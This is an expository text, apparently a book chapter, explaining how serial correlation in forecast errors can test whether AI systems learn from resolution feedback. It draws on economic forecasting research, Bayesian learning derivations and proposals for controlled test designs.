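# Serial correlation in forecast errors as a test of whether AI systems learn from feedback

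## What the test measures and where it comes from

Serial correlation, also called autocorrelation, is a statistical relation between values at different points in a sequence. If a forecaster's errors are serially correlated, its earlier errors help predict its later ones. Economists have tested for this for decades to judge whether professional forecasters make good use of what they know. The same calculation applies to an AI system that makes a series of forecasts and receives the right answer after each. If the system uses those answers, its past errors should be of little help in predicting new ones; otherwise, it may keep making the same mistake.

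In a hypothetical example, two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, one at a time, by giving the probability that the answer will be yes. A question resolves when its answer becomes known, and both forecasters hear the answer (the resolution feedback) before they go on to the next question. Forty of the questions resolve yes, scattered evenly through the sequence. Forecaster A says 20% on half the questions and 60% on the other half, in no particular order. Forecaster B says 60% every time.

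| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Resolved yes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50 | 20 | +0.2 |
| A | 60% | 50 | 20 | −0.2 |
| B | 60% | 100 | 40 | −0.2 |

The error here is the outcome minus the forecast, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. When B says 60% and the answer is no, the error is −0.6; when the answer is yes, it is +0.4. Any forecast above zero gives a negative error when the answer is no, so detecting a habit of overestimating requires averaging the errors over many questions. B's errors average −0.2 both early in the sequence and at the end, after dozens of corrections. A's errors average zero, because the forecasts that are too low offset the ones that are too high.

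The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting skill, does not separate A from B. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. B has 40 errors of 0.4 and 60 of −0.6, which gives 0.28, the same as A's score. The scores can match because a mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, as Diebold and Lopez (1995) explain in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, a survey of statistical methods. For B that is 0.24 plus 0.04, and for A it is 0.28 plus 0. Unlike serial correlation, the Brier score does not depend on the order of the errors, so shuffling B's hundred errors would still give 0.28.

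B could have removed the 0.04 by keeping a tally of the answers and changing its forecasts to 40%. A also has something to learn, because its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is poor. The answer is yes for 40% of the questions whether A says 20% or 60%. But A's past errors don't help predict its next one, so A would pass a test on the sequence of errors even though it hasn't learned everything it could from the feedback.

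B's case also requires a broader term than serial correlation. Many formulas for serial correlation subtract the average error before comparing each error with the next, which removes any constant bias. Error persistence here means that errors continue in the same direction, or are of the same kind, after feedback has exposed them, so it includes constant bias.

A forecaster's score can improve as feedback accumulates even if the forecaster never looks at an answer, because the later questions may be easier. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) repeats the warning that forecasting scores are not comparable when the questions differ. Scores can also improve without feedback when the question stays the same. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 large language models forecast the same event at several successive dates, with access to news up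 to each date. The mean Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. (Most of these questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores are not comparable with the 0.28 above.) The models started afresh at every date and never saw an outcome. The improvement came from the news, since without research tools the forecasts stayed about as accurate as they had been at the start.

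We can assume that human forecasters remember the answers they heard, but an AI system can learn from an answer only through a feedback channel, of which there are three. The answer may appear in the text that the model reads before its next forecast, and any resulting change in its forecasts is called in-context learning. The system may save notes and read them later. Or its developers may use the answers to change the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training. If a system has none of these channels, persistent errors do not show that it ignored feedback. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports serially dependent errors in frozen numerical forecasting models, whose weights no longer change. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) reports that a separate correction component, which receives a pretrained forecaster's past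 errors, broadly improved accuracy without any change to the forecaster, so the errors held useful information that the forecaster itself had no way to use.

### Tests of economic forecasters

The test comes from work on rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's forecasts equal the expected value of the outcome given the information they have. Checking this directly requires knowing what information each forecaster had, which outsiders seldom know and even the forecaster might struggle to list. Zarnowitz (1983), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, avoided this problem by using information the forecaster certainly has, namely their own past errors. If those errors contain a pattern, the forecaster could have found it and corrected for it. Zarnowitz considered this a considerably stronger criterion than absence of bias, and it requires no guess about which data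 or economic models the forecaster should have used. (The next section derives the mathematical result that fully efficient forecasts have unpredictable errors.) The test is still partial because, as Diebold and Lopez point out, one can never check a forecast against everything that was knowable, only against larger and larger parts of it.

The final version of the study, which Zarnowitz (1992) reprinted under the same title, uses 42 quarterly surveys of business economists and analysts by the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, from late 1968 to early 1979. To test for serial correlation, Zarnowitz used the forecasts of the roughly 20 people who had answered more than 12 surveys in a row. The forecasts covered six economic variables, for the current quarter and each of the next three. They gave 452 series of errors, averaging 19 quarters in length.

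Zarnowitz counted an error against a forecaster only if the forecaster could have known about it at the time. Applying this rule took a good deal of work. Governments revise economic statistics for years, so the error that a historian calculates from the final figures is not the one that the forecaster could see, and Zarnowitz had to build a computer file of the successive versions of the data. Timing matters too, because someone who forecasts output three quarters ahead must make the next two forecasts before the first one resolves. Zarnowitz therefore left out every pair of errors in which the earlier one was still unknown when the later forecast was made. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) makes the same point about surveys that ask every month for inflation over the coming twelve months. Because the periods overlap, a single surprise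 affects many forecasts, and the errors correlate even if every forecaster is rational. Zarnowitz's rule applies unchanged to AI systems. An agent that forecasts a March election and a June election on the same day in January cannot use the first result to correct the second forecast.

Even with these allowances, many series failed.

| Variable | Series with significant serial correlation, 5% level | 10% level |
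|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 53.8% | 66.2% |
| Change in business inventories | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Gross national product, current dollars | 21.3% | 37.3% |
| Gross national product, constant dollars | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Consumer spending on durable goods | 16.9% | 23.9% |

If no forecaster's errors had any pattern, about 5% of the series would have failed at the first level and about 10% at the second. Inflation stands out, for a reason much like the case of Forecaster B with the sign reversed. Inflation kept coming in higher than forecast during these years. For the current quarter, 89% of the forecasters underestimated it on average, and for four quarters ahead, 99% did. Zarnowitz multiplied raw errors together without first subtracting their average, so this steady bias raised his coefficients too. When he averaged the whole group's forecasts, inflation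 was the only variable that still showed clear serial correlation. For the other variables, averaging removed much of what was wrong with the individual forecasts.

Zarnowitz concluded that in many cases forecasters seemed not to have learned efficiently from their own errors. He also called the tests neither strong nor direct, and allowed that poor information or unusually large and frequent shocks could explain some of the failures. Others have disputed such results. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, did not reject rationality for a panel of professional price forecasters. They compared individual forecasts with the first published figures and allowed for the fact that one shock can catch many forecasters out together, which leaves far fewer independent errors than a simple count would give.

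Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson raise a more recent objection in *Learning about the Long Run* (2024). They accept that professional forecasters make autocorrelated errors, but show that Bayesian learners, agents who start with a probability distribution over the possibilities and revise it by Bayes' rule, can make such errors too when the task is hard to learn. On this account, the forecasters are learning, but slowly, because the data are not very informative. A failed test therefore rules out an AI system that already knows how its environment works, but does not by itself rule out one that is still learning.

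### Revisions and errors

Zarnowitz compared forecasts of different quarters, whereas the economist William Nordhaus looked at how forecasters revise their forecasts of a single event. Nordhaus (1985), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that in some circumstances this gives a more powerful test. If a forecast already contains all the available information, only news can change it, so the last revision should not help predict the next. In the published version, Nordhaus (1987) tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between successive revisions, meaning that a forecaster who had just raised a forecast was likely to raise it again. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already suggested that this happens because forecasters take in new information slowly,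 or because they dislike large, sudden changes that might make them look inconsistent.

Suppose a forecaster puts this December's inflation at 2%, then at 2.5%, 3% and 3.5%, and the figure comes out at 4%. Each step is half a point upward, so anyone watching could have guessed the next one. Bakhshi and colleagues contrast a smooth path like this with the spiky path of a rational forecast, which jumps when there is news. They also explain that a forecast's error equals the sum of all later revisions, counting the final move to the true figure as a revision. In the example, the first forecast is 2 points too low, and four revisions of half a point make up the difference.

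That identity holds within one question. Across questions, a forecaster can have correlated errors without correlated revisions, or the reverse. A forecaster who gives a single forecast per question makes no revisions before the answer arrives, but may still overestimate every time. A forecaster who reacts too slowly to news will have correlated revisions on each question, but if the news is as often good as bad, the errors on unrelated questions need not be mostly positive or mostly negative. Bakhshi and colleagues found something like the first case in a survey of about 70 British fund managers. The average forecast of annual inflation was consistently above the eventual figure for six of the seven years in the study, but their more robust tests on the revisions found no significant inefficiency. The result illustrates the difference, though seven outcomes are too few to prove much about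 fund managers.

An agent's errors on later questions show whether it learns from resolved ones. Correlated revisions instead reflect how it responds to news while a question is still open. One existing measure for language models, from *Martingale Score* (2025), is of this second kind. It relies on the martingale property, that the expected value of a future belief, given present information, equals the present belief. The score measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which that belief will change, so it detects models whose reasoning reinforces what they already believed. An agent could score well and still learn nothing from being told the answers.

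### The version for AI systems

The test of AI systems in the following chapters is a proposal that combines these older methods. As of December 2026, it is not an established benchmark, and similar existing benchmarks measure something else. *Seq@K* (2026) records whether a model solves a task within a given number of attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. Because the feedback is on the same task, a model can benefit from it without carrying anything over to the next task.

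The nearest benchmark is *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the news of January to March 2026 day by day to AI agents. The agents forecast 330 events and could revise their forecasts as they went. They could read the answer to each question in a file once it resolved, and they could keep notes, so they had two of the three feedback channels. *FutureSim* mentions the third, training on the resolved forecasts, as future work. It scored the agents on accuracy and a variant of the Brier score, which don't show whether an agent's errors in March resembled its errors in January. But calculating the serial correlation of errors requires this kind of record, with dated forecasts and dated answers.

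At least one study has applied the calculation directly to language models, in a narrow setting. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran simulated asset markets in which the traders were language models that forecast the price in each of 30 periods. They then tested whether each trader's error in one period predicted its error in the next, as Zarnowitz had done for human forecasters. However, the traders' own orders set the price they were forecasting, so their errors depended partly on what the other models did.

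## What errors should look like if an agent learns

If a forecaster makes full use of what it knows, nothing it knew when it made a forecast will predict the error. Economists call this forecast efficiency, and Diebold and Lopez treat it as the source of every other property of optimal errors. Zarnowitz's test applies it to past errors, which should not predict later ones. The proof assumes that the forecaster already has the right probabilities, but an agent that is still learning does not have them.

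### Why efficient forecasts have unpredictable errors

Let y be the outcome of a question, f the forecast, and I everything the forecaster knew when making the forecast. The error is e = y − f. Let p be the error on an earlier question whose answer the forecaster had already heard by then. E[y | I] is the expected value of y given I, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

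1. The forecast equals the expected outcome given what the forecaster knows, so f = E[y | I].
2. The expected error is therefore zero: E[e | I] = E[y | I] − f = 0.
3. The earlier error p is part of I, so it is a fixed number at this point and can come outside the expectation: E[p × e | I] = p × E[e | I] = 0.
4. Step 3 holds whatever the forecaster happened to know, so it also holds on average over everything it might have known: E[p × e] = 0.

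Since the average of e is zero too, the covariance between the two errors is zero, and so is their correlation.

For example, suppose a forecaster's last error was −0.6 and it now gives 70% to an event whose probability really is 70%. If the event happens, the error is +0.3 and the product of the two errors is −0.18. If it doesn't, the error is −0.7 and the product is +0.42. Weighted by their probabilities, the two products are −0.126 and +0.126, which sum to zero.

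The argument also works if p stands for something else the forecaster knew, such as the forecast itself. That version of the test detects the bias in Forecaster A from the previous section, whose errors average +0.2 when it says 20% and −0.2 when it says 60%. But the proof does not show that errors are independent, because their size can still be predictable. A forecast of 50% always misses by 0.5, while a well-founded forecast of 95% usually misses by 0.05.

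Step 1 assumes that the forecaster does best by reporting the expected outcome. This holds for squared error, because any distance between the forecast and the expected outcome adds its square to the average penalty. For yes-or-no questions, it holds for any proper score, one that rewards forecasters most, on average, for stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper, but absolute error is not. A forecaster that believes an event has a 70% chance expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.3 from saying 100%. If it says 100% for every such event, its errors will average −0.3 even though it knows the probability exactly.

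The forecaster must also use the correct probabilities. If it gives 70% to events that happen half the time, its errors average −0.2, however carefully it reasoned. Farmer and colleagues stress that the usual tests of rational forecasting therefore jointly test whether forecasters reason well and whether they already know the process that generates the data.

Step 3 fails if the forecaster has not yet received the earlier answer, as with the overlapping forecasts in the previous section. Suppose a price moves up or down at random each day and an ideal forecaster predicts it two days ahead. Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts each cover two days and have one day in common, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Diebold and Lopez explain that optimal forecasts made k periods ahead can have correlated errors up to k − 1 periods apart, but no further.

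### A Bayesian learner with correlated errors

Suppose an agent forecasts the daily temperature at a new weather station by adding a correction to a regional forecast. The station is on average 2 degrees warmer than the regional forecast, and the daily gap varies randomly around that average with a variance of 4. The agent knows the variance but not the average gap. Its prior for the average gap is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so it expects a small gap but does not rule out a large one. Each day it makes a forecast, observes the temperature and updates its estimate of the average gap by Bayes' rule.

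The prior has the same weight as four observations, because the daily variation has four times the variance of the prior. After n days, the agent's estimate of the gap is the sum of the n gaps it has observed, divided by n + 4. Those gaps average 2 degrees, so the estimate averages 2n/(n + 4), which leaves an expected error of 8/(n + 4). At forecast t the agent has observed t − 1 gaps, so its expected error is 8/(t + 3). This is 2 degrees at the first forecast, 1 at the fifth and 0.5 at the thirteenth.

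In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) use the term effective sample size for the number of real observations plus the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. The agent adjusts its next forecast by a fraction of its latest error. This fraction, the learning rate, is 1 divided by the effective sample size, so it is 1/5 after the first answer and 1/17 after the thirteenth. For an agent with this prior, no other way of updating has a lower expected squared error, but the expected error is still positive every day.

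This does not contradict the proof, because the agent doesn't know the size of the gap and its expectations average over all the gaps that its prior allows. If the true gap is b, the expected product of the errors at forecasts s and t is

16(b² − 1) / ((s + 3)(t + 3)).

The b² comes from the part of the gap the agent hasn't learned yet, which pushes both errors in the same direction. The −1 comes from random variation. An unusually warm day makes that day's error positive, but it also raises the next forecasts, which makes later errors more negative.

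| True gap, in degrees | Expected product of the first two errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 |
| 2 or −2 | +2.4 |
| 3 or −3 | +6.4 |

Under the agent's prior, b² averages exactly 1, so the expected product averages zero, as the proof requires. But someone who tests the agent at one station sees only one row of the table. The agent's errors persist if the truth is farther from its first guess than it expected, and tend slightly to alternate in sign if the truth is closer.

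*Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* (Lewellen and Shanken, 2002) found the same split in a model of the stock market. Investors in the model don't know a company's average dividend and estimate it from the dividends paid so far. Given their beliefs, the expected value of the next change in the share price is zero. Given the true average, however, the price tends to fall when their estimate is too high and rise when it is too low. A researcher who looks back over the record can see this pattern. The investors know it exists too, but they can't profit from it because they don't know whether their current estimate is too high or too low. Similarly, the agent at the weather station can expect its errors to lean one way but can't tell which.

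### A forecaster with a constant learning rate

The Bayesian learner's rate falls as evidence accumulates. A simpler forecaster might always adjust by the same fraction g of its latest error. If g is 0.3 and the outcome is 10 higher than the forecast, the next forecast goes up by 3.

Suppose first that outcomes vary independently around a stable mean, with variance V. Let z be the distance of the forecast above the mean and n the random part of the outcome, so the error is n − z. The forecaster then moves by g(n − z), which makes its next distance from the mean (1 − g)z + gn. Over a long sequence, the variance of z settles at gV/(2 − g). The variance of the error is V plus this amount, or 2V/(2 − g). The covariance between one error and the next is

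−gV + (1 − g) × gV/(2 − g) = −gV/(2 − g).

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −g/2. The correlation is negative because the forecaster treats part of each random fluctuation as information about future outcomes. After a high outcome, it raises its forecast, and the next outcome is usually lower than the new forecast.

Now suppose the target is a random walk, which moves by an unpredictable step each period from wherever it was, and the forecaster sees its position exactly. The best forecast is simply the latest position. A forecaster that closes only a fraction g of the distance carries the rest into the next period, where a new step is added:

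next error = (1 − g) × last error + new step.

The correlation between successive errors is therefore 1 − g.

In an intermediate case, the target drifts but the forecaster sees it only through random noise. For any constant rate g, successive errors are uncorrelated if the variance of the target's steps is g²/(1 − g) times the variance of the noise. For g = 0.3 this ratio is about 0.13, and at that ratio 0.3 is the best possible long-run rate.

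| What the forecaster faces, with g = 0.3 | Correlation of successive errors | Mean squared error, compared with the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stable mean, independent noise | −0.15 | 18% higher |
| Slowly drifting target, seen through noise | 0 | the same |
| Random walk, seen exactly | +0.7 | 96% higher |

The forecaster follows the same rule in all three rows. Someone who saw only its errors might call it overreactive in the first and sluggish in the last. The right learning rate depends on how much of each surprise will last, which the forecaster may have to learn as well. *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) models professional forecasters who split each surprise between a lasting trend and a temporary cycle, and adjust their estimate of each by a fraction of the latest error.

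### Learning as an explanation for professional forecasters' errors

Farmer and colleagues' main evidence for slow learning is the average forecast of the three-month US Treasury bill rate in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1981 to 2019. On average, the forecasts were 0.18 percentage points too high one quarter ahead and 0.70 points too high four quarters ahead. Earlier explanations assumed that forecasters update only occasionally or see the data imprecisely. Farmer and colleagues considered these assumptions implausible for professionals who read the news every day and can look up the exact interest rate.

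They instead built a Bayesian learner that sees the data perfectly but doesn't know how interest rates behave. It assumes the rate is the sum of a permanent part, which follows a random walk, and a temporary part, which fades. It has to learn how quickly the temporary part fades and what share of the surprises is permanent. The learner starts in 1951 and forecasts the rate from 1961 onward, using only data available at the time. The table shows how strongly each error predicted the next non-overlapping error.

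| Quarters ahead | Professional forecasters | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The learner's prior implied that most surprises were temporary and would lose half their effect in about eight months. Rates then fell for most of the period after the early 1980s. When they dropped in 1985–1987, 1991–1993 and 2001–2003, the professionals and the learner both kept forecasting a return to normal, so both were wrong in the same direction many times in a row.

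Farmer and colleagues can be criticized for choosing the prior by searching for one that would reproduce the professionals' mistakes. They reply that it was a sensible belief in 1951. Yields on long-term British government bonds, for example, had stayed at or below 6% since 1727, through several major wars. They also tried other priors. One that was almost flat, favoring hardly any values over others, still gave a correlation of 0.35 at one quarter ahead, although it fitted the behavior of bond yields much worse. Another, which approximated what the learner believed at the end of the period, gave 0.33. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on the prior they selected, and the unusual path of interest rates probably accounts for a good deal of it.

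In real data nobody knows the true process, so Farmer and colleagues also simulated 500 histories of 275 quarters each, for learners with three different priors. When the prior was centered on the truth, the average correlation at one quarter ahead was 0.01. When the prior implied that interest-rate movements were less persistent than they were, the correlation was 0.16. When it implied too much persistence, in a simulation with less persistent rates, the correlation was −0.34. The learners whose prior implied too little persistence were still far from the truth after almost 70 simulated years, partly because a slow-fading temporary component and a large permanent component produce similar data.

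### How far this defense reaches

Slow learning excuses persistent errors only when the task is hard to learn. Farmer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner learns quickly if a variable's movements don't last long or if the same pattern keeps returning, as with the seasons. Forecaster B from the previous section, which says 60% a hundred times although the answer is yes only 40% of the time, has an easy task. A Bayesian learner that also started at 60%, and gave that estimate as much weight as ten observations, would have an average error of −0.2 at the start, −0.1 after ten answers and about −0.02 at the hundredth question. Its error would still be −0.18 at the hundredth question only if it gave its starting estimate as much weight as about 900 observations.

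The defense is also weaker if the forecasters had information that the model learner lacked. The learner in the interest-rate study uses only past interest rates. Crump and colleagues studied individual forecasts of 16 US economic variables from 1998 to 2016 and found that forecasters revise their long-run view of one variable in response to news about others. They conclude that models in which forecasters look at only one variable are misspecified. Their evidence does support another part of the explanation, that forecasters try to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. But a learner that also used inflation and unemployment might have recognized sooner that the fall in interest rates would last.

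A more direct check is whether anyone could have corrected the forecasts at the time. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that it is too easy to find patterns in the complete record, which the forecasters didn't have. They estimated each correction using only data available before the forecast, then checked whether it reduced the squared errors that followed. For forecasts three quarters ahead, a correction based on the previous error significantly improved the forecasts for only two of 12 macroeconomic variables (one measure of inflation and the number of new homes started). It made the forecasts worse for most of the others.

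For interest rates, however, just adding the average past error to each new forecast reduced the squared errors for all eight rates in the study, by 13% for the three-month rate and by about 30% for the ten-year rate. So the defense is weakest for interest rates, the case for which Farmer and colleagues developed it. Their Bayesian learner's root-mean-squared error was about 3% smaller than the professionals', but it also used slightly later data. Eva and Winkler accept that rigid prior beliefs about the long run could explain the bias in interest-rate forecasts.

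A forecaster may have been rational even if a correction to its forecasts works in real time. Lewellen and Shanken describe a trading rule in their model market that uses only past data. An investor buys the stock only if past dividends have averaged less than some arbitrary figure. For any fixed true average, this rule makes money over many repeated histories, because a low past average tends to be lower than the truth. Yet rational investors expect no profit from it, because given what they know, the true average is as likely to be below the past average as above it. The successful corrections of interest-rate forecasts show that a different way of learning would have done better over that period, but whether the forecasters should have used it depends on what it was reasonable to believe at the start.

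This problem gets worse when there is more to learn. *Market efficiency in the age of big data* (2021) models Bayesian investors who must estimate how many different company characteristics affect earnings. When there are about as many characteristics as companies, tests on past data usually find predictable returns even though the investors are rational. An AI agent that answers questions on many subjects may likewise have many separate biases to correct and only a few answers to learn from for each.

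The opposite failure is possible when an agent's own decisions determine what it sees. Its forecast errors can become uncorrelated while its beliefs remain wrong. In the model of Kaji and colleagues, a decision maker learns how its actions affect an outcome while choosing those actions based on what it has learned. Suppose that a company's sales are really 10 + 2x when it spends x on advertising, but the company believes they are 14 + x. With costs of x²/8, it will spend 4. Both formulas then give sales of 18, so the company's forecasts are right on average. It would earn 18 after costs instead of 16 if it spent 8, but it cannot learn this from its results. Kaji and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions a Bayesian decision maker of this kind almost never learns the truth, even if its prior allows for every possibility. As it becomes more confident, it varies its actions less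 and stops producing the data that would correct its beliefs.

### The ideal learner as a benchmark

A fair test therefore compares the agent with an ideal learner that gets the same questions in the same order and the same answers at the same times. The tester specifies the learner's prior, calculates the errors it would make and compares the agent's errors with those. At the weather station, an agent whose errors average 1 degree at the fifth forecast matches the ideal learner. If its errors still average 1 degree at the fiftieth, it no longer matches, because the ideal learner's expected error has fallen to 0.15 degrees.

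The expected error depends on the prior, so the tester should try several. At the fifth forecast, the expected error is 0.4 degrees if the prior has the weight of one observation and 1.6 degrees if it has the weight of 16. The agent's error of 1 degree at that point is therefore worse than expected under the weaker prior but better than expected under the stronger one. By the fiftieth forecast, the expected errors are 0.04 and 0.49 degrees, so an agent that is still off by 1 degree has done worse than expected under either prior.

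Unlike economists, testers of AI systems can also run the same agent on many separate sequences. If they draw the true gap at random for each sequence and tell the agent the distribution, the products of the ideal learner's errors will average zero across the sequences.

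## Designing the sequence of questions and the feedback

A test of learning from feedback needs questions whose answers help with later ones. If an agent forecasts the rainfall in Lagos and then the winner of a chess tournament, learning the rainfall wouldn't help even an ideal learner with the second forecast. The answers should share a cause that the agent doesn't know at the start but can infer from them, such as a thermometer that reads too high or a government that usually misses its deadlines. The tester should be able to name this cause before running the test.

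### Choosing the questions

A computer can generate questions whose answers come from a known process. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed language models 100 flips of a biased coin and recorded the probability of heads the models gave along the way. In another test, the models had to infer a person's taste from a series of film ratings. The researchers replaced the titles and genres with anonymous labels, because a model that recognized a film could predict its rating without learning anything from the series. Synthetic questions are easy to produce, and their answers cannot be in the training data. But they are tidier than real problems, and a model may recognize one as a textbook exercise.

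Questions about real events that happened after the model's training ended are closer to the work forecasters do. Live questions can take weeks or months to resolve, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out, so testers often ask about past events as if they were still in the future. A shared cause is harder to find among real events, but testers can ask many questions of the same kind, such as whether an agency will publish a report on time. The recorded answers can also be wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 questions and later resolved them with an estimated accuracy of 95%. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, 72% of sequences of 25 questions would contain at least one false answer, and an agent would be right to give its feedback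 slightly less weight.

Repeated practical tasks are a third option. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had agents do the same computer task three times in a row and then two variants of it, with, for example, a different website or file name. On the easier tasks, an agent called GenericAgent processed about 199,000 tokens (small pieces of text) on the first attempt and 64,000 on the third. It needed 96,000 and 140,000 on the variants, so part of the reduction came from having done exactly the same task before. A forecasting test could change the details every time and ask the agent before each task how many tokens it will need. However, the agent's own behavior would affect the outcome it was forecasting.

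It makes sense to start with synthetic questions, for which the tester can calculate what an ideal learner would do, and then to check whether the result carries over to questions about real events.

### What the feedback contains and how it arrives

The simplest feedback is the outcome. If an agent forecasts 500 and the answer is 460, the answer shows the size and direction of the error, whereas a squared error of 1,600 shows only the size. For yes-or-no questions, an agent that knows its own forecast can usually work out the answer from the Brier score. After a forecast of 60%, a score of 0.16 means yes and 0.36 means no, but after a forecast of 50%, the score is 0.25 either way. Adding an explanation can help the agent too much, because an agent that reads "this source consistently overstates" only has to follow a hint.

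A test that compares kinds of feedback should keep everything else the same in every arm, including the instructions. In *OPERA* (2026), language models ran simulated optical experiments and received either a score alone or the score with a second measure. The instructions also varied, but each kind of feedback was paired with each set of instructions, so the experiment could separate their effects. The feedback condition in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) put a short report on the previous answer before each new item, but it also added sentences telling the model to use the feedback to improve. Those sentences could explain any difference from the condition without feedback.

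Feedback should arrive before the next forecast unless the tester wants to study delay. Some systems also take time to use feedback. The system in *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) stores completed forecasts in memory once the outcomes are known, but updates its policy for choosing forecasting tools only periodically. Errors that persist between two updates are weak evidence of whether the updates work. The tester should record when each answer arrived and when it could first have changed a forecast.

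The choice of feedback channel determines what else the tester must control. Putting the answers in the model's context is simplest. For notes, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) offers a useful method, although its agents carry notes only between forecasts of the same event. It swaps the agent's memory while keeping everything else the same. The memory is either empty or holds the previous forecast and its rationale, with or without the agent's notes.

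If the answers change the model's weights, even random feedback can raise its performance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of a model on identical sample answers with identical random rewards. In one comparison, one version gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the other 2.9. An improvement after training therefore does not by itself show that the model learned from the outcomes.

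### Whether the model sees its old answers

An agent may need to see its old forecasts to discover its own bias, but seeing them can also cause errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that inserting more mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers led the model to make more new ones, an effect separate from that of text length. Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned before answering. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models did worse on a number puzzle after seeing a wrong draft, even when they had correctly judged it to be wrong. Goel and colleagues found that agents treated lessons from their own earlier notes as established facts and then made overconfident forecasts.

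If the lesson concerns an outside source, the model can learn it without seeing its old forecasts, from a list of what the source reported and what turned out to be true. The tester can start each question in a fresh prompt containing this list, then run a second version that adds the old forecasts and a third that adds the reasoning. If errors persist only in the later versions, the old answers are a likelier cause than a failure to use the feedback. In a related comparison, Samanta and colleagues gave models the same coin flips either in one fresh prompt or over a running conversation. The smaller models could give visibly different forecasts in the two formats.

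### The comparison arms

A model may improve during a sequence because it gets used to the format or because the earlier questions themselves contain useful information. To measure how much the answers contribute, the tester runs the same questions in four arms.

| Arm | What the model receives before each forecast | What a difference from true feedback shows |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback | Earlier questions with their correct answers | |
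| No feedback | Earlier questions marked "answer withheld" | The effect of receiving answers |
| Shuffled feedback | Earlier questions with answers that contain another sequence's errors | The effect of the answers being right |
| Summary only | A fresh instance gets a short summary of past errors | The effect of working from the full record instead of a summary |

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) shows why the shuffled arm matters. The researchers gave models earlier attempts at a programming problem, along with scores that were true, reversed or random. In the version with a fixed set of earlier attempts, they tested six models on 60 problems each. Of the 360 model-problem pairs, 147 improved with true scores compared with no earlier attempts, but true scores beat both kinds of false score in only 14 of these. Without the false scores for comparison,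 a tester might have attributed all 147 improvements to the scores.

The count of 14 probably understates the effect of the scores, because Kwon and colleagues treated ties as evidence that the scores didn't matter. If the scores were irrelevant and ties were rare, true scores would still come first by chance in about a third of the 147 cases. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) also reports that models did significantly worse when they had to try something different without seeing any reward. Both studies concern repeated attempts at the same task, so their results may not apply to forecasts.

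In the shuffled arm, the errors have to come from a different sequence. Suppose a source always reports about 60 too much. If the tester shuffles the answers within that source's sequence, individual answers no longer match their questions, but the reports are still about 60 higher than the answers on average, so the model can still learn the bias. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) used a suitable method for a different purpose, moving each episode's feedback along by one so that no episode kept its own. In a forecasting test, the tester can take the source's error at the same position in the next sequence and subtract it from the current report, which gives a false answer that looks as plausible as a true one.

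That study also had a condition in which a constant symbol replaced the feedback. The "answer withheld" label has the same purpose, because removing the earlier questions would also shorten the text.

The summary arm both removes the old record and does the arithmetic for the model. A fifth arm can separate these effects by giving a fresh instance the full list of questions and answers without the old forecasts. If the model does well with the summary but badly with the full list, it can apply the lesson but has trouble extracting it. If it does badly with both, it has trouble applying the lesson. A program should write the summary by a fixed rule, because having the model write it would also test how well the model takes notes.

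### A design with a planted bias

Suppose the tester invents 40 warehouses. In each, a manager reports the number of crates in 25 shipments, one at a time, and the model forecasts how many an auditor will find. The managers overstate every shipment, some more than others. A program creates each sequence as follows:

1. It draws the manager's average overstatement, b, from a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10.
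2. For each shipment, it draws the manager's report at random from between 500 and 900.
3. It draws the overstatement for that shipment from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation 10.
4. It subtracts this from the report to get the auditor's count.

The tester tells the model all of this except b and the individual overstatements. Drawing the report first simplifies the ideal forecast. If the program drew the auditor's count first, the report would be the count plus an error, and an ideal forecaster would also have to consider how likely each count was before the report was known.

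The ideal learner uses the same method as in the weather station example, except that its prior counts as one observation because the two standard deviations are equal. To estimate b after n answers, it adds 60 to the sum of the n overstatements and divides the total by n + 1. If the first report is 640 and the auditor finds 566 crates, the overstatement is 74 and the new estimate is (60 + 74)/2 = 67. If the second report is 720, the ideal forecast is 720 − 67 = 653.

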